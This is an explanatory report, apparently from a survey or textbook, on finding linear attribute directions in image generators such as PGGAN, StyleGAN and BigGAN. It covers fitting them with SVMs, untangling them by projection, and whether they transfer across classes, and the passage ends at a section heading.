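# Linear attribute directions in image generators and their transfer to other classes

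## Generators, latent codes and what counts as a class

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The list is the picture's latent code, and the space of all possible codes is the latent space. Nobody decides in advance what each number means, but after training, moving a code in a fixed direction often changes one recognisable thing about the picture, such as which way a face points, how bright a room is or how old a person looks. Such a direction is called an attribute direction. A common way to find one is to fit a flat boundary, called a linear separator, between the codes of, for example, left-facing and right-facing faces, and take the direction perpendicular to it.

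The examples used to find a direction often show only one kind of image. The direction transfers if it also works on other kinds, as when a "zoom" found with pictures of dogs also enlarges a teapot. Transfer would save the labour of collecting examples for every kind of image. It is also puzzling, since nothing in a generator's training obviously requires it.

### From code to picture

A generator is a function G that turns a latent code z into a picture G(z). The same z gives the same picture, apart from small random details in some designs. To get a new picture, one draws a new z at random, typically from a normal distribution in 100 to 500 dimensions. A class-conditional generator has a second input, a label y such as "golden retriever", and its picture is G(z, y). One can therefore keep z fixed, change y, and see which features of the picture stay the same.

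Most of the early work on attribute directions used generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). Training pits the generator against a second network, the discriminator D, which receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set. The two networks take turns. An update to D makes it better at telling real images from generated ones, and an update to G makes D err more often on the generated ones. Together they play a game over one quantity, which D's updates push up and G's updates push down:

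E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over training images x and the second is over random codes z. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They also proved that, with unlimited capacity, the game has a single optimum, where generated images have the same distribution as the training images and D outputs ½ for every image. After training, engineers discard D and keep G. The objective has no term for pose or age and doesn't require similar images to have neighbouring codes, so any order in the latent space is a by-product.

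PGGAN and StyleGAN are two of the three GANs that recur in this literature. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) introduced PGGAN, which starts training at 4×4 pixels and adds layers until it reaches 1024×1024. Its latent code has 512 numbers, and its best-known version generates celebrity faces. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which changed how the code enters the network. Each trained PGGAN or StyleGAN covers one kind of image, so there are separate StyleGANs, each with its own weights, for faces, bedrooms, cars and cats.

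BigGAN, by contrast, is a single class-conditional network that Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The label selects a learned vector, the class embedding, which acts together with pieces of z throughout the network via conditional batch normalisation. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, trained another BigGAN on Places, a collection of scene photographs whose Places365 edition has 365 classes.

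Brock and colleagues kept z fixed and changed y gradually from one class to another. The object's pose often stayed the same, but whether the image was greyscale depended on the combination of z and class. The evidence is a few rows of images with no measurements, but it suggests that some attributes are encoded in z in a form that many classes share, and that others are not.

Diffusion models have dominated visual generation since 2020, according to *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026). A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, whereas a GAN turns a code into a picture in a single pass. *From Inpainting to Layer Decomposition* (2025) rates diffusion models above GANs in diversity, robustness and scalability. Many of the top systems now use flow matching and rectified flow, which are closely related to diffusion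 but need fewer steps, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026). *LogicVal* (2026) compared recent text-to-image models, including Qwen-Image, which uses diffusion, FLUX.1-dev, which uses flow matching, and GPT Image, which is autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece. The question raised by the GAN experiments still applies because text-to-image models also work with internal vectors, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers have again asked whether a direction found with one subject acts on another.

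### StyleGAN's three spaces

In most GANs, "the latent space" means the space Z of random inputs. StyleGAN has three latent spaces, and a result found in one may not hold in the others.

An eight-layer mapping network first turns the random vector z, which has 512 numbers, into another 512-number vector, w, in a space called W. At each layer of the network that generates the image, a learned linear map plus a constant then turns w into "style" values. These set the strength of that layer's channels, the stacked feature maps from which the network builds the image. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied these values in the successor model StyleGAN2 and called their space StyleSpace, or S. In a 1024×1024 network, S has 9,088 dimensions, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 on the conversion to colour. Each coordinate of S adjusts exactly one channel,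 unlike a coordinate of W, which shifts many at once.

Karras and colleagues argued that inserting W can reduce entanglement, in which a straight move meant to change one attribute also changes another. Suppose the training photographs include long-haired women, short-haired women and short-haired men, but no long-haired men. Codes in Z follow a fixed distribution, so every well-populated region of Z has to produce something that occurs in the training data. If masculinity and hair length ran along two straight axes of Z, some random codes would produce long-haired men. Training prevents this by bending the axes until no region corresponds to long-haired men, which entangles the two attributes. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can straighten the axes again.

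To check this, Karras and colleagues fitted a linear separator for each of 40 facial attributes and measured how much uncertainty about the attribute remained given which side of the boundary a code lay on. On their scale, 1 is perfect and higher is worse. A traditional generator scored 10.78 in Z, and the full StyleGAN scored 3.79 in W. When they added a mapping network to a traditional generator, W scored 6.52 and Z scored 170.29. Training apparently made the attributes less linearly separable in Z because W could represent them linearly instead.

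Wu and colleagues later compared all three spaces on faces, using scores with a maximum of 1:

| Space | Contents | Dimensions | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | random input | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | output of the mapping network | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | one value per channel | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Disentanglement is the degree to which each coordinate reflects at most one attribute, and completeness is the degree to which each attribute depends on at most one coordinate. Informativeness is the accuracy with which a predictor can recover the attributes from the code. S scores highest on all three, but the first two scores are higher when attributes line up with single coordinates. An attribute direction can mix hundreds of coordinates and still work well, so W's low scores on these two measures matter less than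 they seem to. W's informativeness score of 0.97 is probably more relevant to someone who wants to fit a separator in that space. All of these measurements come from face generators, so they show how cleanly an attribute is encoded within one kind of image and don't measure transfer to other classes.

### The first attribute vectors

The idea of editing by direction is older than all three of these GANs. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, took it from research on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". They trained a GAN on about 350,000 cropped faces and tried the same arithmetic with latent codes. As the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) explains, the code of a man with glasses, minus that of a man without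 glasses, plus that of a woman without glasses, gives a woman with glasses. The results were unstable with one example for each term, but consistent when they averaged the codes of three. The same arithmetic on raw pixels produced a noisy overlap of faces.

Radford and colleagues also built a "turn" vector from averaged codes of faces looking left and faces looking right. Adding increasing amounts of it to random codes gradually rotated the faces. They used only differences between averages, with no classifier, and the evidence is a handful of pictures without a success rate. Still, the glasses example resembles a transfer test, because the difference vector came from men and added glasses to a woman. Whether that counts as transfer to another class depends on whether "man" and "woman" are classes or values of an attribute, and the generator had no labels that would settle this.

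### Attribute and class

In this report, a class is a kind of image, such as dogs, bedrooms or oil portraits, and an attribute is something that varies within a class, such as pose, brightness or age. In *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020) similarly distinguish "modal" factors, discrete values that form isolated clusters in the data, such as the object's category, from continuous factors such as size and position. Their distinction differs slightly from the one used here because an attribute can also be discrete. Eyeglasses, for example, are either present or absent, but they count as an attribute because they vary among faces.

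The line between a class and an attribute also depends on the generator. Yang and colleagues trained a single StyleGAN on a mixture of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms, without labels. They then fitted a linear classifier to tell living-room codes from bedroom codes, as one would for an attribute, and moved codes across the boundary. Sofas turned into beds and pillows, while ceilings and floors mostly stayed what they were, and in one example a lamp kept its place. "Bedroom" was a direction in this mixed generator, but it would be a label in a BigGAN trained on Places, and it is a whole network among the PGGANs trained on single scene categories. So any claim that a direction works across classes needs a statement of what the classes were.

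The literature uses "class" in three senses. In a class-conditional generator, a class is a label. All labels share one latent space and one set of weights, so applying a direction found on dogs to a bus means adding the same vector to the latent code z and changing the label y. Inside the network, the label is a vector, which can also represent something absent from the training data. *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs* (2019) describes a search for class embeddings with which a BigGAN trained on ImageNet, its weights unchanged, generated plausible plazas and hotel rooms, neither of which is an ImageNet class.

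In other work, the class is the domain of a fine-tuned generator. For example, researchers take a parent network that generates photographs of faces and train a copy of it, the child, further on cartoons. They then use a direction from the parent unchanged in the child. This requires shared ancestry because two generators trained from scratch have no common coordinates, so the fortieth number of a code in one is unrelated to the fortieth number in the other. Asperti and Tonelli (2022), in *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, found that a linear map can carry codes from one face model to another while largely preserving pose, colours and general appearance, and that around 150 images suffice to define it. But this map has to be fitted first, and both models in each pair generated human faces.

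In text-to-image models, the class is the subject named in the prompt. A researcher may find a "smiling" direction with prompts about a man and try it with prompts about a dog. Prompts can name any subject, so it is harder to say which classes are new to a given direction.

### Three levels of test

"The direction generalises" can mean quite different things depending on which images the testers used.

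The weakest test uses new codes from the source class. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) fitted separators for five attributes in the latent space of a face PGGAN and tested them on other codes from the same generator. Accuracy ranged from 95.6% for eyeglasses to 100% for pose on 6,000 codes whose images had clear-cut attributes, and from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose on 480,000 random codes, which included ambiguous faces. These results are good evidence that the boundary is roughly flat among faces, but they provide no evidence about other classes, such as cats.

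A stronger test fits one direction to examples pooled from several classes, then checks it on each class. Success shows that a single vector can work for all of them, which fitting a separate direction for each class would not. But because every class contributed examples, the vector may be a compromise that works only for those classes.

Only held-out classes, which contributed no examples for fitting the direction, fully test transfer. Plumerault and colleagues ran this test with BigGAN for horizontal position, vertical position and size. Without using a classifier, they shifted or zoomed a generated picture, searched for the code that best reproduced the altered version, and fitted a direction to many such pairs of codes. They combined the pairs from ten ImageNet classes to fit one direction per factor, then measured its effect on ten other classes, where the directions also changed position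 and size. Those ten classes were held out only when fitting the directions. BigGAN itself had trained on photographs of all twenty classes, so such experiments test how a generator organizes classes it has already learned.

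## Fitting a linear separator and editing along its normal

In 2015 Radford and colleagues made their "turn" vector by subtracting one average code from another, and judged the result by eye. InterFaceGAN, which Shen and colleagues developed for face generators, instead fits a linear classifier and measures how well the resulting directions work. Later papers on face editing often use it as a baseline.

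### From random codes to a direction

A latent code comes without a label, and the only way to find out whether it belongs to an old face or a young one is to generate the picture. Shen and colleagues therefore labelled the pictures and gave each code the label of its picture. With a PGGAN trained on celebrity faces, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw 500,000 random codes and generate a face from each. The sample has to be large partly because this PGGAN rarely produces eyeglasses.
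2. Score every picture with an attribute network. Shen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and trained it on CelebA, a collection of labelled celebrity photographs. It outputs scores for smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, and the positions of five facial landmarks, which show whether the head turns left or right.
3. For each attribute, sort the codes by score and keep the 10,000 highest and the 10,000 lowest.
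4. Train a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier with a flat boundary, on a random 70% of those 20,000 codes. Its input is the code alone, without the picture.
5. Take the vector perpendicular to the boundary, known as the normal, and scale it to length 1. This is n.
6. To edit a face with code z, generate a picture from z + αn, where α is the size of the step.

With a positive α, the face turns right, smiles more, gets older, looks more masculine or gains eyeglasses, depending on the attribute. A negative α does the opposite. "Gender" here means the attribute network's binary prediction from appearance. The generator's weights never change, so an edit requires one vector addition and one more pass through the generator.

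Step 3 discards 96% of the codes because the attribute network makes mistakes on ambiguous pictures, such as middle-aged faces, and the extremes of the ranking contain fewer wrong labels.

People can also supply the labels. Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, fitted an SVM in the same way and repaired some faulty faces by moving their codes towards the good side. Stap, Bleeker and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Image Generation and Manipulation for User-Specified Content*, similarly used 250 hand-sorted images to find a direction that often removed the circular blotches StyleGAN sometimes produces.

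### What the classifier computes

A flat boundary in latent space consists of all codes z with v·z + b = 0. Here v is a vector of 512 weights, b is a single number, and v·z is the dot product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. The vector v is perpendicular to the boundary. Let yᵢ be +1 for a code in the high-scoring group and −1 for a code in the low-scoring group. A linear SVM has the v and b that minimise

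½‖v‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(v·zᵢ + b))

The sum penalises misplaced codes. A strip extends 1/‖v‖ to either side of the boundary. A code on the correct side and outside the strip adds nothing. A code inside the strip or on the wrong side adds an amount that grows with its distance from the strip's edge on its correct side. The term ½‖v‖² favours a short v, which means a wide strip, and the constant C sets the weight of the penalties relative to this term. Dividing v by its length gives n.

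Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021) note in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls* that the published InterFaceGAN code sets C to 1. *Robust Text-driven Image Editing Method that Adaptively Explores Directions in Latent Spaces* (2023) applies the same objective to other vectors, namely image features from CLIP, which is a model that matches pictures with text. The two groups are images that fit a user's written instruction and images that don't, so the instruction replaces the attribute network.

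The number b shifts the boundary without turning it, and editing uses only the normal n. In *InterFaceGAN*, the longer journal version of the original study, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) fitted the SVM with and without b and got almost the same direction. The fitted b was small, so the boundary passes close to the origin of the latent space.

### Logistic regression and differences of means

Logistic regression also fits a flat boundary, but with a different penalty. Each code contributes log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(v·zᵢ + b))), which is tiny for codes far out on the correct side but never zero. Every code therefore has some influence on the boundary, whereas the SVM's boundary depends only on codes in the strip or on the wrong side. When the groups are well separated, the two methods usually give similar normals.

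Stap and colleagues used logistic regression in the W space of a StyleGAN they had adapted to take text. They sampled 1,000 codes, had a commercial face-analysis service label the generated images for smile, gender and age, and used the fitted weights as the edit direction. Larger samples did not improve their scores. *Transforming Facial Weight of Real Images by Editing Latent Space of StyleGAN* (2020) also uses logistic regression, fitted to about 10,000 generated faces that a co-author had sorted by hand into thin and heavy.

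Subtracting the mean code of one group from the mean code of the other, as Radford and colleagues did, looks like a cruder method. It is in fact a limiting case of the SVM. Suppose C is very small. Then ½‖v‖² dominates, v becomes so short that the strip covers all the codes, and every code pays a penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = C Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ

With N codes split equally between two groups, this equals C·N/2 times the difference of means (high group minus low group). The normal of a very wide-margin SVM therefore points along this difference. Doubinsky and colleagues tested the whole range of C on faces, using groups in which the other attributes were balanced. They found that lowering C reduced unwanted changes while the wanted change stayed almost the same, and that the plain difference of means did best.

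Whether the three methods agree also depends on the space. Codes in Z spread equally in every direction. If an attribute depends only on a code's position along n, the two groups differ on average only along n, and with enough codes all three methods should recover n. Codes in W spread much further in some directions than in others. In a StyleGAN trained on faces, the top 100 of 512 principal components hold 85% of the variance, according to *GANSpace* (2020). A difference of means in W leans towards the directions of large spread, even where these have little to do with the attribute. A classifier can partly correct for this, so the choice of method matters more in W than in Z.

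A direction can also be found from pairs of images with and without an attribute. *Everything is There in Latent Space* (2022) converts both images in each pair to codes and subtracts one code from the other. Each pair gives a slightly different vector. The method combines these vectors with a singular value decomposition, which finds the line that best fits them all, because the simple mean proved more sensitive to outliers.

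### Accuracy on clear-cut and ordinary faces

The clear-cut codes in Shen and colleagues' accuracy test were the 6,000 that they had kept out of training, and the ordinary ones were the 480,000 that they had discarded in step 3. The table gives the percentage accuracy in PGGAN for all five attributes:

| Test codes | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 extreme codes | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
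| 480,000 other codes | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

The second row matters more. The extreme codes come from the top and bottom 2% of the ranking, so the gap between the two groups is wide, and boundaries at quite different angles could separate them with few errors. The 97.9% for age shows that very old and very young faces lie on opposite sides of the boundary, which is a weak requirement. People editing pictures will also mostly start from ordinary codes like the 480,000.

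The drop from 97.9% to 75.3% has at least two possible causes. The attribute network may mislabel middle-aged faces, in which case the boundary is more accurate than its score indicates. The journal version suggests this explanation for the weak results on ordinary codes in StyleGAN's Z space. The true boundary may also be curved, in which case a flat one can't follow it exactly. The accuracy figures are consistent with either cause.

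Accuracy is also an indirect measure of a direction, because it depends on both the boundary's position and its orientation, and an edit uses only the orientation. When an attribute is rare, even a useless classifier can score well. If one face in ten wore glasses, a classifier that labeled every face "no glasses" would be right 90% of the time.

Shen and colleagues found that boundaries in StyleGAN's W space separated ordinary codes much better than boundaries in its Z space, and also better than those in PGGAN. This agrees with the separability scores that Karras and colleagues reported.

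### Why a yes/no classifier gives a continuous control

The SVM's labels record which way a head is turned but not how far, so turns of 10° and 60° to the right both count as "right". Yet moving a code along the pose direction turns the head gradually. The turn even continued towards profile views, which are rare in the PGGAN's training photographs, although only StyleGAN produced high-quality profile views.

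The explanation lies in the signed distance. For a boundary through the origin, the signed distance of a code is n·z, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Shen and colleagues assume that the attribute score f of the generated picture is proportional to it:

f(G(z)) = λ n·z

Here λ is a positive constant. Because n·n = 1, replacing z with z + αn adds α to the distance and therefore λα to the score, whatever the starting face. The classifier is used only to find n, and α sets the size of the change.

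That the picture changes gradually is no surprise, since a generator is a continuous function. It is less obvious that the attribute should change in proportion to the distance. Nitzan, Gal and colleagues, in *LARGE*, tested this by using the direction as a measuring instrument. They ran a photograph through an encoder, a network that finds a latent code whose generated picture resembles the photograph. Then they computed the code's signed distance d from an InterFaceGAN pose boundary and converted it to degrees with a straight line:

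yaw = a·d + c

Yaw is the left-right angle of the head. On real photographs, a linear function of distance from the boundary accounted for 92% of the variance in yaw (R² = 0.92), and more complicated curves did no better. A linear function has two parameters, so two photographs with known angles are enough to calibrate it. For a boundary with a known offset, a distance of zero corresponds to a face looking straight ahead.

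The encoder returns a separate vector for each layer of StyleGAN instead of a single w, which gives a larger space known as W+. Some layers don't affect pose, so Nitzan and colleagues computed a distance for each layer and took a weighted sum, with more weight on layers that affect the attribute. When Shen and colleagues moved the codes of all 18 layers along the pose direction, the pose score changed by 0.51. Moving only the first two layers changed it by 0.42, and moving the last ten had no measurable effect.

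The method also worked for age, with a direction derived from the text prompts "old face" and "young face" rather than from a classifier. Its average error was 7.46 years with 20 labelled photographs, while CORAL, a network built for ordinal problems such as age estimation, needed 20,000 to reach 7.59. Nitzan and colleagues point out that a straight line is an odd fit for age, because a face changes far more between 8 and 13 than between 30 and 35, and they don't expect linearity to hold for every attribute. In a generator trained on pictures of leaves, a direction fitted to only "healthy" and "sick" labels could sort leaves by how diseased they looked.

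They also tested whether distances to a separator in other image features would predict the angle as well. They fitted SVMs to raw pixels, to features from networks trained on ImageNet and to features from a face-recognition network, and measured distances in the same way. All gave larger errors than the distances in StyleGAN's latent space, and some did worse than always guessing the average angle. So the nearly linear relation between distance and angle seems to come from how the generator arranges its latent codes.

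The PGGAN accuracies give a rough estimate of how strongly distance from the boundary correlates with the attribute score. If both are normally distributed and the boundary sits in the middle, the 90.3% accuracy for pose implies a correlation of about 0.95, and the 75.3% for age implies about 0.71. The squared correlations are 0.91 for pose, close to the 0.92 that Nitzan and colleagues measured in another generator, but only 0.51 for age. By this estimate, distance from the age boundary explains about half of the variation in the attribute network's age score, and some of the rest must be error in the score itself.

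A good fit across photographs shows that codes at a given distance from the separator tend to have a given yaw. Editing also requires that moving a code to that distance produces that yaw. The journal version tested this by editing 2,000 faces and scoring them again. In StyleGAN's W space, the score of the edited attribute rose by between 0.41 for eyeglasses and 0.54 for age.

### How far a code can move

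Random codes in Z lie surprisingly close to any boundary through the origin. The signed distance n·z is a weighted sum of 512 independent standard normal numbers, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. Such a sum is itself a standard normal number, whatever the direction. About 68% of codes therefore lie within 1 unit of the boundary and 95% within 2, while fewer than one in a million lie beyond 5. In a sample of 500,000, one would most likely find none. (Shen and colleagues also prove a general inequality, but it is much looser and guarantees at most about 96% within 5 units.)

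Five units is still short compared with the length of a random code, about 22.6 units (the square root of 512), or the distance between two random codes, about 32 units. Almost all of both comes from the hundreds of directions unrelated to the attribute, so a small step can turn a young face into an old one while leaving most of the face unchanged.

It also limits how far a code can be edited. A code that starts at −1 on the gender axis and moves by 3 ends up at +2, where ordinary codes are common. If it moves by 10, it ends up at +9, and the generator practically never received such a code during training. In Shen and colleagues' example, gender edits near the boundary preserved the person's identity, but beyond about 5 units the face no longer looked like the same person. As α grows further, αn becomes much larger than z, and codes that started far apart end up pointing in nearly the same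 direction. Different faces then converge on one extreme face for each attribute. Shen and colleagues blame the linear assumption for these failures and suggest non-linear edits for long moves.

Long moves also have side effects, which differ between latent spaces. When Shen and colleagues turned a StyleGAN head a long way by moving its code in Z, the skin colour changed too. Edits in Z and W looked alike near the boundary, but edits in W worked better over long distances. The researchers also used a face-recognition network to measure how much each edit changed the face's identity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gender edits changed it by 0.61 in PGGAN, 0.51 in StyleGAN's Z and 0.40 in W. Smile edits changed it by 0.24, 0.31 and 0.21 respectively. W preserved identity best for every attribute except pose, where identity changed by 0.46 in W and 0.41 in Z.

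### Entangled attributes

Adding glasses to a PGGAN face with the raw SVM direction also tends to make it older and more masculine. The angles between the attribute directions predict these side effects. If two directions n₁ and n₂ have length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, and a step of α along n₁ changes the distance from the boundary normal to n₂ by α times that cosine. If the cosine is 0, the second attribute does not change, and if it is 1, the two directions are the same.

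Shen and colleagues computed these cosines for PGGAN. They also computed how strongly the attribute scores correlate across the 500,000 generated faces:

| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Pose and any other | −0.06 to −0.04 | −0.02 to 0.00 |

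The columns are similar because the correlation between two scores equals the cosine between their normals when each score is proportional to a signed distance and codes spread equally in all directions. The small differences in the table show how far the linear model is off.

The correlations come from the training photographs. Shen and colleagues ran the attribute network on CelebA-HQ, the dataset used to train PGGAN, and found nearly the same correlations as among the generated faces. Older men in these photographs wear glasses more often than other people. A generator that imitates the photographs has to reproduce this pattern. Because the distribution of codes in Z is fixed, it can do so only if the attribute directions are not perpendicular. The entanglements vary with the training set. Smile and gender, for example, are unrelated in CelebA-HQ but correlated in FFHQ, the dataset used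 to train the StyleGAN face model.

The fitting procedure can also mix attributes. Doubinsky and colleagues found that in a random sample of PGGAN faces, most of those with glasses were old men and most of those without were young women. A boundary fitted between these groups partly separates men from women, and the difference between the groups' means mixes the attributes even more directly.

The resulting side effects can exceed the intended change. When Doubinsky and colleagues moved PGGAN faces along an SVM direction for looking younger, the age score changed by 0.15 and the gender score by 0.31, in the feminine direction. Editing any image with this vector applies the same mixture, even if the image belongs to a class where the two attributes have no such connection.

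### Subtracting one direction from another

Shen and colleagues remove entanglement by projection, which they call conditional manipulation. To change age and keep gender fixed, subtract from the age direction the part that points along the gender direction. The cosine is 0.49, so

p = n_age − 0.49 n_gender

The dot product of p with n_gender is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, and moving along p no longer changes the distance from the gender boundary. But p is shorter than 1. Its squared length is 1 − 0.49² = 0.76, so its length is 0.87, and dividing by this gives the new unit direction:

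n_new = 1.15 n_age − 0.56 n_gender

The direction n_new makes an angle of about 29° with n_age. Moving a code by 3 units along n_age shifts it by 3 units in age and 1.47 in gender. The same step along n_new shifts it by 2.6 in age and does not change gender. Shifting age by 3 units therefore takes a step of 3.4 along n_new, and a longer step is more likely to take the code outside the region of ordinary codes.

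Fixing two attributes at once takes more care. Suppose one wants to add glasses and keep both age and gender. It's tempting to subtract 0.38 times the age direction and 0.52 times the gender direction, but those two overlap, so this would remove their shared part twice. The face would then get younger. The correct step is to subtract the projection onto the plane that contains both, which with the cosines in the table works out as

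p = n_glasses − 0.16 n_age − 0.44 n_gender

This vector has a length of 0.84 and is perpendicular to both. In one such example, Shen and colleagues add glasses to a face with little change in age or gender.

Doubinsky and colleagues measured how well projection works in PGGAN and compared it with balancing the groups before fitting. To balance them, they sorted a million generated faces by their combination of glasses, gender, smile and age, then drew 1,000 faces in total, about equally from each combination. Glasses-wearers and others then include about the same share of men, so the difference between their mean codes has little to do with gender. The table shows how the scores changed when they moved faces along each version of the glasses direction. A negative age change means an older face.

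| Glasses direction | Change in glasses | Change in gender | Change in age |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, random sample | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.29 |
| Same SVM, after projection | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Difference of means, balanced sample | 0.32 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Projection removed about two thirds of the side effects, but also about a third of the intended change. Balancing did slightly better on both measures, but it needs enough examples of every combination. When Doubinsky and colleagues increased the sample from 1,000 faces to 10,000, there were too few examples of the rare combinations and the entanglement returned.

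The more two attribute directions overlap, the less of the original direction remains after projection. At a cosine of 0.9, only 44% of its length is left. Projection can also remove only directions that have already been found. In the StyleGAN edits of Stap and colleagues, some faces acquired earrings as they became more feminine, and in one smile edit a blue jacket turned red. Removing these effects by projection would require directions for earrings and jacket colour, and therefore labels for both.

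### Why projection fails in W

Shen and colleagues found that nearly all the attribute boundaries in StyleGAN's W space are already perpendicular to one another, so projection subtracts almost nothing there. Under the linear model, the attributes should therefore be independent, but making a face older in W still added glasses. In Z, where the age and glasses directions overlap, projection separated the two attributes.

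Perpendicular and uncorrelated mean the same thing only when codes spread equally in all directions, as they do in Z but not in W. In a flat cloud of points stretched along the diagonal between two perpendicular axes, for example, points far along one axis also tend to lie far along the other, although the cosine between the axes is 0. *Improved StyleGAN Embedding* (2020) deals with this unevenness by transforming W into a space where the codes form a ball and their coordinates are uncorrelated.

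Uneven spread only partly explains why glasses appear. If the glasses score were proportional to the distance from the glasses boundary, a move perpendicular to the glasses direction would leave the score unchanged, however the codes were spread. Since glasses do appear, the linear model must be wrong somewhere in W. According to the journal version, linear classifiers may not find very accurate boundaries there. *SC2GAN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which examines the successor model StyleGAN2, similarly argues that projection removes linear relations between attributes but leaves non-linear ones. It also explains that most codes for old faces in W belong to people with glasses, so a path from a young face without glasses towards the old region tends to end among glasses-wearers.

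Estimates of how entangled W is vary with the measure. Doubinsky and colleagues considered the plain SVM directions in W good enough to use without projection. The glasses direction changed the glasses score by 0.51 and the gender and age scores by only 0.09 each. But in the same experiment, the age direction changed the age score by 0.20 and the glasses score by 0.11, more than half as much. Naveh and Hel-Or (2022), in *Multi-Directional Subspace Editing in Style-Space*, report stronger entanglement. They gave StyleGAN faces independent random targets for five attributes, edited all five at once with InterFaceGAN and measured the correlations between the changes. Independent targets should give correlations near 0. They found 0.60 between age and glasses and 0.57 between age and gender, but only 0.10 between pose and smile. They also found that larger edits have larger side effects, which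 may explain part of the disagreement, because Doubinsky and colleagues took small steps.

Since StyleGAN receives its code separately at each layer, one remedy is to move the code at only some layers. According to the journal version, the third and fourth layers account for 0.44 of the 0.45 gender effect. Editing selected layers works less well for attributes that involve the whole face. When Chen and colleagues aged a child's face this way, it did not gain glasses, but it also lacked the sagging cheeks and drooping eyelids of old age.

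Balanced sampling is also difficult in W. Chen and colleagues tried it and found few codes for the rare combinations. Those codes often produced poor images, and one of the resulting directions made faces unnaturally dark. To create the missing examples, they applied an entangled direction to selected layers, which produced, for instance, old faces without glasses, and then searched W for codes that reproduced those pictures. They added these codes to the original sample and fitted the separator again. For all six attributes tested, the new direction changed other attributes much less. The new age direction also brought back the sagging cheeks, because it acts on all layers at once.

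## Why a direction from one class can act on another

The edit z + αn contains no class label. Whether a direction found on dogs also changes a bus in the intended way depends on how the generator uses z for each label. A simplified linear model shows what transfer requires, though no real generator follows it exactly.

### A linear model of transfer

Take a class-conditional generator such as BigGAN and one attribute, for example the size of the object in the frame. Suppose the attribute score of the picture G(z, y) is

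s(z, y) = c_y + b_y·z

The number c_y is the average score in class y. The vector b_y contains the effect of each latent number on the score in that class. Shen and colleagues assume that, for faces, the score is proportional to n·z, which is the case of a single class with an average score of zero.

If the codes are normally distributed, a separator fitted on class A has a normal n_A that points along b_A. A step α along n_A then changes the score in class B by

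α(b_B·n_A) = α‖b_B‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between b_A and b_B. The average c_B has dropped out, so it doesn't matter if buses usually fill more of the frame than teapots. Transfer needs an attribute that varies in class B, since otherwise ‖b_B‖ is close to zero, and it needs a small angle θ.

Suppose the latent code has only two numbers and b_A = (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so n_A = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows how four classes respond to a step of length 1:

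| Class | b | Response to its own direction | Cosine with b_A | Response to n_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| C | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The vector of class B is 16° from that of class A, so the direction borrowed from A loses only 4% of its effect. The edit appears to fail in classes C and D. In class C the attribute hardly varies, so no direction could work better. In class D it varies as much as in class A, and a direction fitted on that class, (0.8, −0.6), would change the score by 5. Telling these two cases apart requires fitting a direction on the target class as well as observing the weak edit.

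The angle between the borrowed direction and b_B doesn't have to be tiny. The borrowed direction keeps 87% of its effect at 30° and half at 60°. A longer step can make up the loss, but at 60° most of the step is perpendicular to b_B and may change other things in the picture, and doubling α to restore the full effect doubles those changes too.

Some attributes also don't change linearly with the code. For example, an object can't move beyond the edge of the frame, however far the code moves. Plumerault and colleagues therefore write the attribute as g(u·z), where z is the code, u is a direction and g is an increasing function that may curve. If horizontal position is spread evenly across its range while u·z is normally distributed, the slope of g has to equal the normal density. A centred object then moves at a rate of 0.40 of the range per unit of u·z, but an object at u·z = 2 moves at a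 rate of only 0.05. The angle still determines whether a direction from another class works, but the size of the effect also depends on the starting picture.

### Does the separator find b_A?

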